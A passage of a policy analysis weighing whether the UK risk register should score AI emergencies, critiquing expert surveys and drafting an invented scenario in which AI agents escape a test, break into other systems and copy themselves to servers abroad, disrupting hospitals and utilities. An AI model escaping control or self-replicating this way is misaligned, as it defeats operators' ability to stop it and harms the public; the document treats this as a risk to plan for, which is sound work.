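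The precautions would nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, but the UK likelihood score would be 4 with or without them.

The experts' ranking also depends on how one combines their answers. By average severity on the 1-to-5 scale, false information was among the top five risks and misalignment was not, even though the experts thought misalignment was more likely to be catastrophic. Averaging treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, but a 4 can mean a hundred deaths and a 5 means more than a million.

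### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, financial losses above US$100 billion, or harm of a similar order in one of eight other areas, such as privacy, the environment or democracy. The first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000 in losses, while the top of the UK's impact scale equates one death with about £10 million. Relative to deaths, a financial loss therefore counts as a catastrophe far more easily on the Delphi scale than on the UK's.

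The two thresholds would lead to different UK scores. If a disaster killed a million people worldwide, spread in proportion to population, about 8,000 of them would be in the UK, which scores 5 for deaths. If a disaster cost the world $100 billion, spread in proportion to national income, the UK's share would be a little over £2 billion, which scores 4 for economic cost.

Losses above $100 billion are also more likely than the word "catastrophic" suggests. In a pilot, the researchers set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year. If experts added up the losses over five years, a risk that cost $10 billion a year would total $50 billion, half the new threshold.

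Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that a small change in them could move a risk above or below 10%. They recorded the chance of each level of harm, but not which kind of harm the experts had in mind. An official therefore can't work out the chance of mass deaths, the figure that matters most for emergency planning.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If four of five experts gave a risk a 2% chance and the fifth gave it 50%, the average would be 11.6%, a figure none of them believed. The panel did disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. The confidence intervals reflect this spread of opinion but can't correct an error the experts share.

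Such an error is plausible. The researchers note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. They found their results were within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms, but that is a large gap on the UK matrix, where 10% scores 4 and 1% is on the boundary between 2 and 3.

Readers also can't combine the 24 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because many of the categories overlap. An AI-designed disease, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyber attacks". If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. The researchers didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

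Several of the highest AI risks would not fit on a matrix of emergencies. Competition between developers makes accidents more likely but isn't an event that responders can deal with, and power usually becomes concentrated over years. A UK official would treat both as chronic risks.

The two surveys don't corroborate each other as much as their similar conclusions suggest. Greg Sadler, who led the stress test, co-authored the Delphi paper, and Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, contributed to the stress test. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. The Australian panel gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of causing perhaps nine deaths, while the Delphi panel gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The far smaller harm should be much more likely, even in one country, so the wording and the choice of experts probably had a large effect on the answers.

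### A draft entry for loss of control

A register entry has to describe one specific emergency. In this invented scenario, a software company is testing AI agents in an isolated environment when they break out. They get into other organisations' computers, copy themselves to rented servers in several countries and keep working on their original task. Several hospitals, a payment company and a water company shut down systems to keep the agents out. It takes two weeks to find and stop every copy, and the victims need three months to recover.

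| Field | Draft entry | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Agents escape from a test | An agent did so in 2026 | Whether better security will prevent it |
| Spread | They enter outside systems and copy themselves | Agents entered outside systems in 2026 | Whether the copies could survive for two weeks |
| Services | Hospitals, payments and water are disrupted | Effects of past cyber attacks and software failures | How many organisations the agents would reach |
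| Deaths | 50, from delayed treatment (score 3) | Very little | Almost the whole figure |
| Economic cost | £2 billion (score 4) | Costs of past outages | The size of this one |
| Public outrage | High | Reactions to other technical failures | Whether people would react differently to AI |
| Likelihood | 4.9% over five years (score 3) | Reports of escapes | Most of the calculation |
| Confidence | Low | | |
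| Owner | Cabinet Office | It announced the government's work on AI incidents | Ministers' choice |

The likelihood comes from three invented numbers:

1. Agents escape from tests ten times a year worldwide.
2. One escape in 50 gets beyond the point where the operator can quickly stop it.
3. One in 20 of those does this much harm in the UK.

Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 such emergencies a year, or a 4.9% chance of at least one in five years. Developers' reports could provide the first number, if developers report reliably, but nobody has the records needed to calculate the other two. If one escape in ten became hard to stop, the five-year chance would be 22% and the likelihood score would be 4. If only one in 500 did, the chance would be 0.5% and the score would be 2.

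The choice of time period is also a judgement. Officials assess accidents over five years, which suggests using five for AI, since no person intends the harm. But an AI agent can adapt to defences as an attacker does, and its abilities are changing quickly. Both are good reasons to use two years instead.

If the most severe kind of harm sets the impact score, this entry scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, the same as flooding and heatwaves in the 2026 register and well below a pandemic. This score is a poor guide to the risk from AI as a whole, because it depends on the scenario chosen. A brief break-in that costs one company a few million pounds would probably score 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact. An AI system that people could never bring back under control would score 5 for impact, but experts' estimates of its likelihood would differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

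Officials could publish all three, as they do for small, medium and large chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They would then have to decide whether the largest version is a reasonable worst case or one of the "highly unlikely extremes" that the UK leaves out. If they judged it too extreme, the register would omit the outcome that worries many AI researchers most.

### The case for a scored entry

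The best argument for giving AI an entry in the register is that a named owner would then have to plan and rehearse a response, which listing it as a chronic risk doesn't require.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, argued for similar preparations in September 2025. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by Whittaker, summarises the Centre's report for the law firm Burges Salmon. The Centre wanted the government to test the country's response regularly, with leading AI companies taking part. It also wanted companies to report serious incidents, and ministers to have new powers to demand information from companies, direct what they do and restrict access to a model during a crisis. It cited Covid-19 as a lesson in preparing for unlikely disasters.

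The summary doesn't mention the risk register, and the government could do all of this without a score. But writing an entry would expose the need for such powers. In the draft scenario, responders have to find copies of the agents on servers in several countries, and some of those servers belong to companies that have done nothing wrong. An owner who listed finding the copies as a necessary capability would have to ask who could order those companies to act. According to the Centre, the government doesn't have the powers it needs.

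Adding AI to a register might achieve little by itself. Years after officials listed severe space weather, most response plans for it were still missing or untested. The same could happen with AI, since its effects also cross many departments. Supporters of listing AI can reply that space weather did get a forecasting centre, and that auditors could identify the missing plans because the register had made somebody responsible for them.

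The choice of who owns the AI risk would matter a great deal. The Delphi panel gave governments and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for addressing nearly all the risks. It gave less to the companies that run data centres, which might be the only ones able to switch off an escaped agent. The Cabinet Office could bring all of these groups together, but it also compiles the register, so as owner it would be scoring its own risk, and outside challenge would be even more important than usual.

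### The case against, and the replies

Critics can object that there is no record of how often AI emergencies happen. The method for assessing the risk is also unsettled. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject that needed research. A score of 3 could make a guess look as reliable as a flood estimate based on a century of records.

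The usual reply is that the register already includes risks with no useful record, such as a large nuclear or biological attack. Officials can plot a wide range of uncertainty, as they did for digital resilience failure. Under the 2019 rules, a risk needed only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year to be considered, and even a sceptic might accept that the draft scenario is more likely than that. This is a convincing case for listing AI, but its rank would still be unreliable, because a likelihood anywhere from 0.5% to 22% could put it above or below most of the register.

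Overlap is a more serious problem for some AI threats than for others. The Australian panel's top-priority threat, access to dangerous capabilities, probably doesn't need its own entry, because the response to an AI-designed disease would be much the same as the response to any other biological attack.

Loss of control has a stronger case for a separate entry, because responders would also have to stop the system itself. In the draft scenario, the cyber entries do cover the work at the hospitals and the water company, so critics could still say they cover most of the response. Officials could settle this with an exercise. If teams could contain the agents using the existing cyber plans, a separate entry would add little.

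AI is also hard to score because it changes quickly. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. A five-year likelihood estimate would then have to cover systems very different from today's, and a written scenario could be out of date before anyone rehearsed it.

Officials no longer wait for a periodic review to update a risk, but a quick update helps only if the risk's owner notices the change. The response plan is also harder to change than the score. For example, a plan to cut off a few large data centres would do little if the same AI agents could run on ordinary computers.

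A two-year period would reduce this problem, and so would planning for tasks that are likely to remain necessary, such as contacting developers, isolating networks and running hospitals without computers. These tasks don't depend on whether AI scores 3 or 4, so the government could list loss of control, assign responsibility for it and rehearse the response, while publishing the likelihood only as a wide range.

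### How much risk is acceptable?

Even with an accurate score, ministers would still have to decide whether to accept the risk. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in how the UK governs AI. The first was the need to define the harms and acceptable risks. Others include safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. These all depend to some extent on the first. For example, an official would need to know how much danger justified stopping a model.

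Other technologies have such limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces them to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War, and notes that governments have yet to agree on an equivalent for AI. AI is also often compared with aviation. The University of Queensland (2026) put the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million and said experts' assessments of AI risk were at least 4,000 times higher. However, the AI figure depends on the accuracy of the experts' opinions, while the aviation figure comes from counting crashes.

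MIT's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action to reduce it. The paper cites American dam safety guidelines, but that standard doesn't transfer directly because it concerns physical disasters at particular dams, whereas the study's definition of catastrophe includes purely financial losses.

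The UK also faces a 5–25% chance of a pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. A limit on acceptable risk would be much more useful for AI than for a natural disease, because governments can stop a company from releasing an AI model but cannot forbid a pandemic.

A limit would need a rule for uncertainty as well as a number. Suppose Parliament decided that an AI incident costing the UK more than £1 billion should have less than a 1% chance of happening in five years. The draft scenario's central estimate of 4.9% is well above that, but its range of 0.5–22% extends below it. Developers could probably carry on if the government had to prove that the limit had been broken, but if the burden of proof were on them, they would have to stop until they had better evidence. Aviation regulators put the burden on the manufacturer, which must show that an airliner meets safety standards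 before it carries passengers.
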